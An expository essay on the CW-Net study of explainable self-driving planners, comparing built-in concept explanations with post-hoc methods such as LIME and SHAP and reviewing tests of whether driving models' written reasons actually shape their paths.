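# Built-in concepts versus post-hoc explanations in the CW-Net self-driving study

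## The car, its planner and the question of why it stopped

CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network) is a method for explaining a self-driving car's decisions while it drives. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the self-driving company Motional developed it, and *Nature* published their paper on 2 September 2026. The method works on the planner, the part of the car's software that chooses its next path. It makes the planner score its options through named driving situations, such as "close to cyclist", and shows those names to the people in the car.

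*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), Motional's own account of the work, introduces the problem with a scene in which a car driving itself along a clear road in good weather suddenly brakes and stops, and nobody on board can see why. It describes the scene from the positions of a driver, a robotaxi passenger and an engineer testing the system. They need different answers. The driver must quickly decide whether to take over, and afterwards needs to know whether the car will do the same thing at the next junction. The passenger has no controls and mostly wants to know whether there is a hazard outside or a fault inside. The engineer has to find out which piece of software made the car stop, and what triggered it, to know what to repair. A message like "stopping for vehicle ahead" could calm the passenger even if it were false, but it would give the driver a wrong idea of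 the car and send the engineer to the wrong piece of software.

Drivers call such stops phantom braking. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated complaints about them in Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. It described the alleged defect as braking that the driver-assistance system triggers, while switched on, without the driver expecting or requesting it. The agency distinguished this from automatic emergency braking, a separate system that monitors the road whether or not driver assistance is on. According to the OECD's *US Regulators Close Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation After AI Software Updates* (2026), the investigation covered nearly 695,000 cars, and the agency closed it after software updates sharply reduced complaints. The agency had no reports of crashes or injuries and judged the risk low.

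Tesla's driver assistance is a different product from Motional's robotaxi, and that outcome is only partly reassuring. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* raises a concern about rarer events, such as a car that brakes inexplicably and blocks an oncoming emergency vehicle. A person may then have to react fast, and will react badly if they have misunderstood the car.

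### From the sensors to the brakes

Finding the cause of a stop is hard partly because several pieces of software connect the cameras to the brakes. Hu (2025), in *Technical Speaking*, a post by a Motional engineer, describes the traditional design as a sequence of modules. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects. Tracking follows those objects over time, and prediction estimates where they will go. Planning then chooses the car's path using rules that engineers wrote, and control operates the steering, accelerator and brakes to follow it. Hu acknowledges that this design is easy to inspect and debug. However, each module passes on only the information its engineers selected, small errors grow from one module to the next, and the rules start to conflict as their number grows.

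The planner therefore receives only a summary of the street. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) lists what that summary contains for DriveIRL, the Motional planner whose design the CW-Net team later modified. Each road user appears as a type, a box with a direction, and a speed. A detailed map adds lanes, crossings, traffic lights and speed limits, and the planner also receives the car's own motion, its route and a short stretch of recent history. MIT News describes planners as processing camera and lidar data directly, but Motional's technical papers treat perception and planning as separate steps. If the perception system detects a parked car that isn't there, even a planner that works correctly will brake for it.

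The planner outputs a trajectory, which is a series of future positions, each with a heading and a speed. The car does not always follow this trajectory exactly, because Motional surrounds its learned planners with safety systems that follow explicit rules. DriveIRL has a filter that discards trajectories likely to end in a collision before the planner scores the rest. Another rule-based system, the wrapper described in *Lab2Car* (Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024), acts after the planner has chosen a trajectory. It treats the trajectory as a rough sketch, uses the sketch and the surrounding traffic to set limits, such as how far forward the car may go at each moment, and then computes a smooth path within them. The CW-Net team used this wrapper to put their planner on a real car. The car also had an emergency braking procedure that could stop it regardless of what the planner had chosen.

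These systems can greatly change the car's behaviour. Heim and colleagues tested the wrapper on Urban Driver, a planner that imitates human driving, in 1,602 simulated scenes of 30 seconds each. When the car simply followed the planner's trajectory, it averaged 0.057 front collisions per scene. When the wrapper was set to keep the car behind other road users, that average fell to 0.010, and the average distance covered fell from about 215 metres to about 112. On a private track, the safety driver (a trained person at the wheel) had to take over twice when the wrapper was ignoring moving obstacles, because the planner failed to stop for a vehicle ahead, but the car stopped by itself with the full wrapper.

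To the driver, a stop feels the same whether the planner chose it or a safety rule imposed it, but the two cases call for opposite conclusions about the planner. In one of the CW-Net road tests, the planner chose a path that would have hit a cyclist, and emergency braking stopped the car.

### How the planner picks a path

The planner in the CW-Net study keeps DriveIRL's basic scheme. It generates a set of candidate trajectories, scores each one on how human-like it is, and selects the highest-scoring one.

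In DriveIRL, hand-written code generates possible motions along the route, typically between 50 and 150 of them. They range from hard braking at 5 metres per second squared to moderate acceleration at 1.5. The scoring step can only choose among these candidates. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which presents a successor with a better generator, reports that most of DriveIRL's candidates braked or accelerated too much for the scene, and that sometimes none was suitable. The car may therefore stop abruptly just because no gentler candidate was available.

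The scoring is the part that the planner learns. Engineers used to write scoring formulas by hand, but Phan-Minh and colleagues say that an adjustment that improves driving in one situation often makes it worse in another, so they turned to inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward, a number that rates how good an outcome is, and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that some unstated reward guided the skilled human drivers in the recordings, and works backwards from their behaviour to a reward that would account for it.

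The training program goes through the recordings scene by scene. Suppose the car ahead slows down, and the generator's candidates include a hard stop, a gentle slowing and no change of speed. The human expert slowed gently, so the program marks the candidate closest to that as the right answer. The model scores all the candidates and converts the scores into probabilities. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to make the marked candidate more probable. Scenes the model still gets wrong count for more than scenes it gets right. This matters because most driving is monotonous. Almost 90 percent of the scenes in DriveIRL's dataset were tagged "straight".

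The planner in the CW-Net study learned from 80 hours of expert driving, which is little for Motional. DriveIRL had a dataset of more than 500 hours in 2022, and TreeIRL used 1,360 hours in 2025.

A high score, then, means that a trajectory resembles what an expert would have driven. It does not explain the choice, because the recordings show that the human braked but not why. If experts often slowed down where a parked van and a crossing pedestrian appeared together, the recordings do not show which of the two the learned reward should respond to. The model may learn to respond to either, or to some mixture of them, and drive acceptably until it encounters one without the other.

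### Why nobody can look the reason up

With a rule-based planner, an engineer who wants to know why the car stopped can search for the rule that fired. A learned planner also has something like rules, but Tomov and colleagues write that planners that imitate human driving store them "implicitly in the weights of a neural network". No single weight stands for "cyclist" or "keep your distance". Each weight affects many decisions, and its effect on each depends on the other weights. People call such a planner a black box because an engineer can inspect every weight and still not know what the car will do at the next crossing.

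Even a tiny neural network can be hard to interpret. DriveIRL's scoring model had only about 88,700 adjustable numbers, and it used inputs that people can understand, such as the time left before a collision, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the greatest jolt along the path. Phan-Minh and colleagues called these features "relatively interpretable". But the network adjusted its representation of each feature based on all the others before adding them up. By the last step, the number derived from "time to collision" could also reflect the speed limit and the car's recent movements. Understandable inputs therefore do not guarantee an understandable reason for the output, and any method that puts named concepts inside the planner faces the same difficulty.

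Learned planners tend to fail in rare situations that their training data hardly covers, and Heim and colleagues point out that the opacity of the learned rules makes these failures hard to predict. They conclude that such planners need guardrails that people can read. Guardrails limit the damage from a planner's bad choice, but they don't alert the safety driver to it. After a run of uneventful stops, the driver can even come to trust a planner whose bad choices the guardrails have been correcting.

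### The study and its planner

The CW-Net paper, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, deals with this gap between the car and the person's idea of it. A mental model is a person's working idea of how the car decides, which they use to predict what it will do. Eoin Kenny, the lead author, did the work as a postdoctoral researcher at MIT and has since moved to J.P. Morgan Chase. The senior authors are Julie Shah, who directs MIT's Interactive Robotics Group, and Momchil Tomov of Motional. The other six authors were also on the Motional team, including the company's chief executive, Laura Major.

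Seven of the nine authors work for the company whose car they were testing, which gives them a stake in the result. It also let the team test a working robotaxi on a private track and on public roads around Las Vegas. Tomov notes that most research on explaining self-driving software has stayed in simulation.

The CW-Net paper appeared as a preprint in November 2024 and was revised in December 2025 and June 2026, before *Nature* published it that September. Some of the studies and figures changed between versions, so numbers from the first preprint may not match later ones.

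The researchers tested a planner that was not Motional's best. Tomov describes it as an earlier experimental version that performed competitively but had "notable gaps, which CW-Net could help explain". The choice makes sense for this kind of study, because a planner that almost never surprises anyone gives a safety driver few wrong beliefs to correct, and the experimenters would have had to wait a long time for a stop worth explaining. But the odd behaviour in the road tests is little evidence of how often Motional's current cars misbehave, and the explanations probably had more to contribute than they would have had in a better car. By February 2025, Hu was describing a newer Motional planner with a learned generator and additional training by reinforcement learning.

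One way to tell the people in the car why it stopped is to leave the planner as it is and have something else, such as a second model, examine the decision and explain it. This is called a post-hoc explanation. Whatever produces it plays no part in the decision, so the car drives exactly as before, but the explanation can be wrong without the car's behaviour revealing the error.

The other option is to rebuild the planner around built-in concepts, which are named situations whose values the planner must use to reach its decision. The display then shows quantities that went into the score. However, changing the planner might make it drive worse, and the concepts are limited to a vocabulary that people chose in advance. Kenny and his co-authors chose this option. Kenny's reason, as quoted by MIT News, was that in high-stakes settings "it's important that the explanations are not potentially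 misleading."

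## Post-hoc explanation and the authors' case against it

"Post hoc" is Latin for "after this", and machine-learning researchers use it in two senses. It can mean after the decision, when it describes an explanation that comes from outside the decision itself. It can also mean after training, when it describes a component that engineers add to a model that has already learned its task.

CW-Net is post hoc only in the training sense. The researchers plugged it into the middle of an existing planner, as MIT News describes, but its concepts take part in every decision. A related technique, the post-hoc concept bottleneck, is post hoc in the same sense. A concept bottleneck is a layer of named concepts through which all information must pass to reach the output. The German AI organisation appliedAI explains that these layers used to require extra labels for training and usually left the model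 less accurate than an unrestricted one. Researchers tried to avoid both problems by adding the layer to a finished model. The concepts still help produce the output, so they aren't post-hoc explanations in the decision sense.

From here on, "post-hoc explanation" means an explanation that plays no part in the decision. A program could observe the planner and show an explanation on the dashboard before the car slowed down, but the explanation would still be post hoc because the car would have braked in the same way without it. The CW-Net team designed a parallel version of this kind, in which the network that computes the concepts runs beside the planner without affecting it.

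### Plausible and faithful

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish whether an explanation is plausible, meaning that people find it convincing, from whether it is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Researchers often confuse the two.

An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, describe a hypothetical network that detects cancer in medical scans by reacting to irrelevant marks. If a post-hoc explanation instead highlights a patch of tissue that looks relevant, the clinician has no reason to object and trusts the prediction on the wrong grounds.

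*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) reports the reverse case. A classifier sorted online newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94 percent of test posts right. The explanation for one of its predictions listed words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". These are absurd reasons for calling a text atheist, but they fitted what the classifier had learned. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training posts, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism group.

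People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation. Asking users whether an explanation makes sense therefore measures only its plausibility. To illustrate the danger, Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's real reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further, arguing that pursuing plausibility in AI explanations is an ethical issue because persuasion serves whoever is explaining.

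### The argument and where it comes from

Kenny and Tomov have each defended the design in a few sentences. Neither sets out a full argument, but their remarks imply one:

1. People at the wheel act on the explanations they see.
2. An explanation produced outside the decision can differ from the decision's real cause.
3. A wrong explanation that sounds convincing misleads the people who act on it.
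4. In high-stakes settings, therefore, the explanation should be part of the decision.

Kenny told MIT News that CW-Net is "causally faithful", which "provides certain guarantees around the explanations". The authors use this term for an explanation made of the only values that the final decision stage receives. Tomov contrasts the concepts with "educated guesses generated after the fact" and with natural-language explanations, which people can understand but which may be inaccurate. Kenny earlier called post-hoc explanations "potentially misleading". The complaint is that nothing rules out an error, and Kenny and Tomov don't claim here that such explanations are usually wrong.

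The best-known version of this argument comes from *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018). "Explanations must be wrong," Rudin wrote, because an explanation that matched the black box perfectly would be a complete copy of it, making the black box unnecessary. If a simpler explanation agrees with the model 90 percent of the time, it is wrong the other 10 percent, and since the user doesn't know which cases those are, they have reason to doubt the explanation in every case.

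I think the first of these steps needs care, though Rudin's second point is much harder to answer.

A simpler explanation has to leave something out, but it can do so without naming the wrong cause. "The car braked for the pedestrian" omits nearly everything the planner computed and can still be true. However, even if most explanations are right, it remains uncertain which ones are wrong.

Rudin also warns that a second model can copy a black box's predictions without using the same information. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a second model built on race could reproduce many of the predictions and wrongly suggest that the original models use race. Rudin believes that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a commercial risk score that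 US courts use. ProPublica fitted a simple model that included race and concluded that COMPAS also depended on race. The parked van and the crossing pedestrian could cause the same confusion, because an explanation based on vans can predict the braking of a planner that reacts only to pedestrians.

Rudin proposes a more drastic remedy than CW-Net, which is to use models that people can read in the first place. Rudin argues that these are often just as accurate when the data consist of meaningful features. CW-Net keeps the neural network and makes only its final stage work through named concepts, so the computation that produces the concept values is still a black box.

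### People do act on explanations

To test whether explanations change people's minds, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier. It was supposed to tell wolves from huskies, but every wolf in its 20 training photographs stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier. After seeing explanations that highlighted the parts of the image behind each prediction, only three did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

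*Explaining vision-based driving models* (Zablocki, 2025) reports a test of counterfactual explanations, which show a small, meaningful change to the input that would change the model's output. Here, each explanation was an altered picture of the street in which the model would, for instance, judge that the car could move left. People who had seen such pictures predicted the model's decisions on new scenes correctly 70 percent of the time, against 52 percent for people who had not. The model also had a flaw that nobody had told the participants about. Obstacles on both sides of the road influenced its judgement of whether the car could turn right. Among participants who saw explanations, 65 percent found this flaw, while none of the others did. Each group had only 20 people, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

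These results support the claim that people act on explanations, but the explanations were all post hoc, and they helped. Jacovi and Goldberg would object that better performance doesn't prove faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the model when punctuation was highlighted and make better decisions, although the highlighting had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. This objection is weaker against the driving test, because participants had to identify a specific, real flaw.

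None of the participants was driving. The nearest evidence from a car is the CW-Net test with the cyclist. Tomov reports that the safety driver became more cautious after the display showed that the planner was not basing its decisions on the cyclist. That is only one driver on a test track, but the driver reacted as the argument assumes.

### How LIME and SHAP explain a decision

LIME and SHAP are two of the most common post-hoc methods. Both are feature-attribution methods, which score each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output.

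LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016. To apply it to a planner that has just chosen to brake, an engineer would first describe the scene in simple yes-or-no features, such as a cyclist, a vehicle ahead and a red light. LIME then creates thousands of variations of the scene by switching features off at random, and runs the model on each one. Finally it fits a simple weighted sum to the results, choosing the weights that make this error as small as possible:

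$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here $f(z)$ is the model's output for a variation, $g(z')$ is the weighted sum's estimate of that output, and $\pi_x(z)$ makes variations closer to the original scene count for more. The weights in the sum are the explanation. If the cyclist gets a large positive weight, removing the cyclist from scenes like this one usually makes the model less likely to brake. The explanation holds only near the original scene, and LIME limits the number of features so that a person can understand it.

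*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. Suppose a planner's score for braking averages 0.2 across all scenes. In one scene, the score would be 0.4 if the planner were given information about only a parked van, 0.5 with only a pedestrian, and 0.9 with both. If the van comes first, it adds 0.2 and the pedestrian then adds 0.5. If the pedestrian comes first, it adds 0.3 and the van then adds 0.4. SHAP averages over the two orders, which gives the van 0.3 and the pedestrian 0.4. Added to the starting value of 0.2, these give the actual score of 0.9.

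For any number of features, the value for feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

where $F$ is the set of all features, $f(S)$ is the output to expect when only the features in $S$ are known, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only division of its kind with three properties. The contributions add up to the output, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's value never falls when a change to the model makes that feature matter more.

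The proof concerns how to divide the credit and doesn't show that the model calculated anything this way. In practice, SHAP values are usually estimates. Twenty features already have more than a million subsets, so programs sample them, often assuming that the features vary independently, which they rarely do in traffic. Lobet and Chiaromonte note that when features are correlated, several explanations can fit the model's behaviour near a given input equally well.

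They also claim that any post-hoc explanation is "necessarily a rationalization", because most models contain no importance scores for a method to discover. That seems too strong. If an engineer deletes the cyclist from a recorded scene and the planner no longer brakes, the engineer has learned that the cyclist's presence affected the braking, whether or not the planner computed an importance score for cyclists.

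### Tests of post-hoc explanations

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues devised a simple test for explanations that have little to do with the model. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that supposedly mattered for a network's output. If the map reflects what the network has learned, erasing that learning should change the map. The researchers therefore replaced the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer starting at the output, and compared the maps before and after.

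Some maps changed as they should, including those from plain gradients, which measure how much the output would shift if each pixel changed slightly, and those from Grad-CAM, which does something similar at a late layer of the network. But the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same however much of the network the researchers scrambled. In a second test, the researchers trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise them, and Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit as if it were evidence.

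The failing maps looked convincing because they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained network. Outlines usually coincide with the object in the picture, where a person expects the evidence to be. Even for some methods that did react to the scrambling, the shape of a bird remained visible in the map long after much of the network had been randomized. This is good evidence that a wrong explanation can mislead, since an analyst checking these maps by eye could easily have accepted them. Jacovi and Goldberg also cite earlier work in which even experts put too much trust in explanations with no guarantee of faithfulness.

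Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps for images, so the failures they found don't directly apply to LIME or SHAP. Several of the methods passed, but passing proves little, because a map can depend on the network and still leave out most of what the network does. Rudin shows maps for one photograph that look almost the same whether they explain the label "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute". The maps show which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them.

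More recent work has found a similar weakness in SHAP. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP's values for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of altering those features directly. SHAP was moderately good at identifying which features mattered, with correlations of about 0.26 to 0.28, but its values had no significant relationship with whether a feature pushed the output up or down. An explanation would be of little use to a driver if it correctly identified a cyclist as important but could not reliably indicate whether the cyclist made the car more or less likely to brake.

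*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) attributes such failures to explanations that break one of two conditions. An explanation should correctly predict what happens when someone changes the input, and the changes should be of a kind that appeared in the model's training data. According to the paper, gradient methods break the first condition because they measure the effect of tiny changes, while people care about large ones. Methods that delete parts of the input break the second because the model was never trained on inputs with missing parts. This second problem may be milder for a planner like Motional's, which receives a list of road users rather than raw pixels, because removing a cyclist from the list still leaves an ordinary street scene.

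Post-hoc methods that use concepts have a similar problem. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, say that such explanations "are not always faithful to the model" and present a network with built-in concepts. Like the CW-Net team, they are proposing an alternative to post-hoc methods, which could bias their assessment of those methods.

Researchers also disagree about how to measure faithfulness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two common tests that delete parts of the input. The comprehensiveness test removes the features that the explanation ranks highest and checks how far the output drops. The sufficiency test keeps only those features and checks whether the output stays about the same. Suppose a planner would brake for either a red light or a stopped car, and both are present. An explanation that names only the light scores well on sufficiency,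 because the light alone would make the car brake, but poorly on comprehensiveness, because the car would still brake without the light.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that these two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, and that a third common measure can disagree with both. It concludes that the right measure depends on what the explanation claims and what people will use it for. For example, a driver who wants to know whether the car will stop at the next red light needs a different test from an engineer who wants to know everything that could have caused this stop. The claim that "post-hoc explanations are unfaithful" therefore means different things under different measures, and one experiment could not establish all of them.

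### The defence of post-hoc methods

Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME to work with any model. This is an advantage for a company like Motional, which keeps changing its planner. The same tool can explain the old and new planners and help engineers compare them, whereas built-in concepts require work on the planner itself.

LIME can be slow. In 2016, it took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a collection of 1,000 decision trees, but about ten minutes to explain one from a large image network. Computers are faster now, but LIME still has to run the model thousands of times for each explanation, so it suits an engineer reviewing a recording better than a driver in traffic.

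Post-hoc explanations can also be checked. Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on simple classifiers that used at most ten features for any prediction, so that they knew which features mattered, and LIME recovered more than 90 percent of them. A deep planner is far more complicated, and nobody has a list of the features that matter in its decisions to check an explanation against. But engineers can still test a proposed reason by changing the scene. Zablocki describes a test that adds traffic to a lane in an image or removes it, and measures how the model's decision changes.

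Zablocki's summary of the field reverses the CW-Net team's ranking. It rates counterfactual explanations, which are post hoc, as faithful, and driving models that are "explainable by-design" as not faithful, because these models learn to drive and to describe their driving at the same time, and nothing forces the descriptions to match the driving. CW-Net differs in that its final stage has to use the concepts. Still, the comparison shows that built-in explanations aren't always more faithful than post-hoc ones.

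The first CW-Net preprint, from November 2024, acknowledges that post-hoc explanations are often faithful. The case for building the explanation into the decision therefore depends less on how often post-hoc explanations fail than on whether the person relying on them can detect a failure. An engineer can check an explanation that cites a cyclist by deleting the cyclist from a recording and rerunning the planner, but a safety driver has only a second or two and must trust the display.

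Even so, Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherent interpretability is a claim until proven otherwise", and that built-in explanations should face the same tests as post-hoc ones. Researchers once treated attention, a mechanism by which a network weights parts of its input, as a built-in explanation, until later studies cast doubt on it. Lobet and Chiaromonte found a similar problem in image networks they built, which had to construct each prediction from its explanation. The simplest version predicted accurately, but its explanations highlighted the right objects little better than chance. Better versions clearly beat Grad-CAM before fine-tuning, but after tuning both, the researchers needed extra training techniques just to match it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) follows Jacovi and Goldberg's advice more directly by applying Adebayo and colleagues' scrambling test to an image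 network that is interpretable by design. The network's maps passed the test, changing substantially as its weights became random.

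## Explanations in words from driving systems

Anyone can understand "stopping because a pedestrian is crossing" without knowing anything about the software. The strength of Tomov's objection to such explanations depends on how the system produces them, because engineers have connected text to driving in several ways, some much looser than others.

### Borrowing the controller's attention

*Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) describes an early system with two networks. A controller uses dashboard camera images to predict how the car should accelerate and turn. A text generator writes what the car is doing and why, for example that it is slowing because there is a stop sign.

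The controller uses attention, the weighting mechanism that researchers once took for a built-in explanation. It divides the picture into 240 regions, describes each region $i$ at time $t$ with 64 numbers, $x_{t,i}$, and gives it a weight $\alpha^c_{t,i}$. The weights add up to 1. The layers that choose the acceleration and the turn receive the picture only as a weighted sum:

$$y_t=\sum_{i=1}^{240}\alpha^c_{t,i}\,x_{t,i}$$

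A region with a weight near zero has almost no influence on the driving, so the text generator shouldn't cite anything in it. Kim and colleagues tried two ways of enforcing this. In the strongly aligned version, the generator works directly from the controller's weighted sums. In the weakly aligned version, it computes its own weights, $\alpha^g$, and training penalises it for departing from the controller's:

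$$\lambda\sum_{t}\sum_{i}\alpha^c_{t,i}\,\bigl(\log\alpha^c_{t,i}-\log\alpha^g_{t,i}\bigr)$$

The penalty is zero when the two sets of weights match, and it grows when the generator gives little weight to a region that the controller weighted heavily. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts.

Kim and colleagues call the resulting sentences introspective explanations because they draw on the system's internal state. They compare them with rationalizations, which justify the behaviour after the fact. To produce rationalizations, they removed the penalty, so the generator still received the controller's outputs but could base its explanation on any part of the image. In one clip, the controller gave weight to the vehicle ahead, and an aligned generator attributed the slowing to the slow car in front. The unaligned generator wrote that the car was turning right.

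Even the introspective explanations are post hoc, since they don't affect the decision. The team trained the controller first, froze it and then trained the generator, so the controller would give the same commands without the generator. The attention map narrows down the possible reasons but doesn't determine which one the generator gives. If the map covers both a red light and a stopped car, the generator can cite either.

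The generator learned to give reasons from explanations written by annotators, who watched 77 hours of driving video, imagined themselves as driving instructors, and wrote down what each driver did and why. Kim and colleagues admit that these explanations are observers' rationalizations. They add that nobody can obtain a true explanation, meaning a human account of what the controller was computing. The generator therefore learned which reasons people find natural for a scene.

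Human judges then rated the output on 250 clips. At least two of the three judges accepted 66.0 percent of the weakly aligned explanations, 64.0 percent of the rationalizations and 62.4 percent of the strongly aligned ones. The best and worst versions differ by only nine clips, too few to rank them. The judges could only assess whether an explanation suited the video, so the ratings measure plausibility. They provide little evidence about whether explanations improve when the model that generates them attends to the same places as the controller.

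Kim and colleagues could train the controller to concentrate its attention on fewer regions, which made the attention maps easier to read and generally improved the written explanations. But the average error in predicted acceleration rose from 2.29 to 2.68 metres per second squared when training encouraged this concentration moderately, and to 5.02 when it did so most strongly.

### Systems that answer questions

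Large language models later made text explanations far more flexible. With LingoQA, a 2023 project on question answering for driving video, a person can ask about a scene and get an answer, both in ordinary words. The first CW-Net preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024), cites LingoQA as an example of language models providing post-hoc explanations. The preprint criticizes a group of earlier studies, including LingoQA, as theoretical, unfaithful or tested only in simulation, but it doesn't specify which of these faults applies to LingoQA.

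A model's correct answers about a street scene may not reliably show how it drives. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) contains 7,285 questions about which things in a scene affect the car. For example, a car might go through a green light while a pedestrian waits at the crossing and another car is parked on the shoulder. The light is the reason the car proceeds, the pedestrian would matter only after stepping out, and the parked car is irrelevant. The benchmark also includes 1,000 reference paths for altered scenes, such as the same junction with a red light, to check whether a model's driving changes along with its answers.

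The best of 13 models answered 70.6 percent of the questions correctly, and four did worse than guessing. Training a general model to drive made it worse at these questions, by between 2 and 34 percentage points. Across models, accuracy on the questions had no statistical relationship with accuracy on the paths, though with so few models, only a strong relationship would have shown up. When the question changed the scene, most models either overreacted or kept almost the same path.

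### Writing first and steering second

Newer driving models put the text before the action. A vision-language-action model is a single system that takes in camera images, generates text and outputs a path for the car. *Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes a prominent example, which works in four steps:

1. An image encoder converts the camera frames into tokens, the units a language model works with, and the system adds the car's recent motion.
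2. A language model generates a short text, one token at a time. It names a driving decision and its causes, for example slowing down because of speed bumps ahead.
3. A second network, the action expert, starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, which cover just over six seconds of driving. At each step it reads the language model's stored results for the images, the past motion and the text.
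4. Simple equations of motion turn these pairs into positions and headings.

NVIDIA reports that the whole process takes 99 milliseconds, and has run it on a car in city traffic.

The model writes the text before the path, but the third step can produce the path without using the text. Write $x$ for the images and past motion, $c$ for the text and $a$ for the path. The model first draws the text from $p(c\mid x)$ and then the path from $p(a\mid c,x)$. Because the second expression also includes $x$, the action expert can compute the path from $x$ alone. If a pedestrian steps out, the images can lead separately to a sentence about the pedestrian and to a path that brakes. The sentence would then match the action without contributing to it. CW-Net prevents this by giving its final stage only the concept values.

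Ordinary training does little to prevent this. The model learns to imitate recorded paths and written reasons that already fit them, so it can do well by learning each separately. NVIDIA acknowledges that this training "does not explicitly enforce alignment" between the text and the path, and that the two can contradict each other.

### Changing the text to see whether the path follows

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested whether the path a driving model produces depends on the text it generates. They had a model generate text for a scene, altered the text, and then had the model produce a path from the altered text and the original images. In one condition, they deleted the text. In another, they used a language model to rewrite the decision, so that nudging left around a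 truck on the right became nudging right around a truck on the left.

Any change of wording may shift the path slightly, so the team also tested a paraphrase and subtracted its effect. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The distances in the table are averaged along the path and over 349 recorded driving events. For scenes in which the model's unaltered text indicated a move to the left or right, the last column shows how often the path ended on that side.

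| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.005 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |

Manalu and colleagues conclude that the link between text and action is weak, since the largest effect of new wording was only 19 percent of the effect of blanking the cameras. But blanking the cameras is a drastic change to compare against. For Alpamayo-1.5, the rewritten decision moved the end of the path about 2 metres more than a paraphrase did, which is a lot on a city street.

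Deleting Alpamayo-1.5's stated reason altogether changed its path no more than rewording it did. A false instruction could change the path, but the model apparently didn't depend on its stated reason to produce its usual path.

AutoVLA shows almost the opposite pattern. Its path ended on the stated side in 89 percent of cases, but the content of the text had less influence than whether there was any text. A passenger could use the text to predict which way the car would go without learning why. In ORION, a fourth model, the planner receives an internal summary instead of the written text, and changing the stated decision had no more effect than paraphrasing the text.

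The two Alpamayo models' paths ended on the stated side no more often than chance would predict. The count may somewhat understate how well their words matched their paths, because NVIDIA's list of driving decisions includes brief nudges after which the car returns to its lane. On a bending road, a path could include a nudge to the left and still end to the right. Even so, the stated direction was almost useless for predicting where the path would end.

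The same team also edited the camera images to remove an object that the model's text had cited. The new text consistently stopped mentioning the object, so the text does respond to the scene, but the path did not always change. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 first generated a text that gave a truck blocking the left side of the lane as the reason for nudging right. With the truck removed, the text gave a reason for nudging left, but the path stayed about the same.

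Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) reached a harsher conclusion in an earlier study, *More Than Meets the Eye*. They trained their own models on about 50,000 scenes from Motional's nuPlan dataset. A model that wrote out its reasoning scored 92.56 on a three-second planning test, and one that produced only a path scored 92.58. When the team replaced the decision in the text with an incompatible one from another scene, the first model's score fell only to 92.39.

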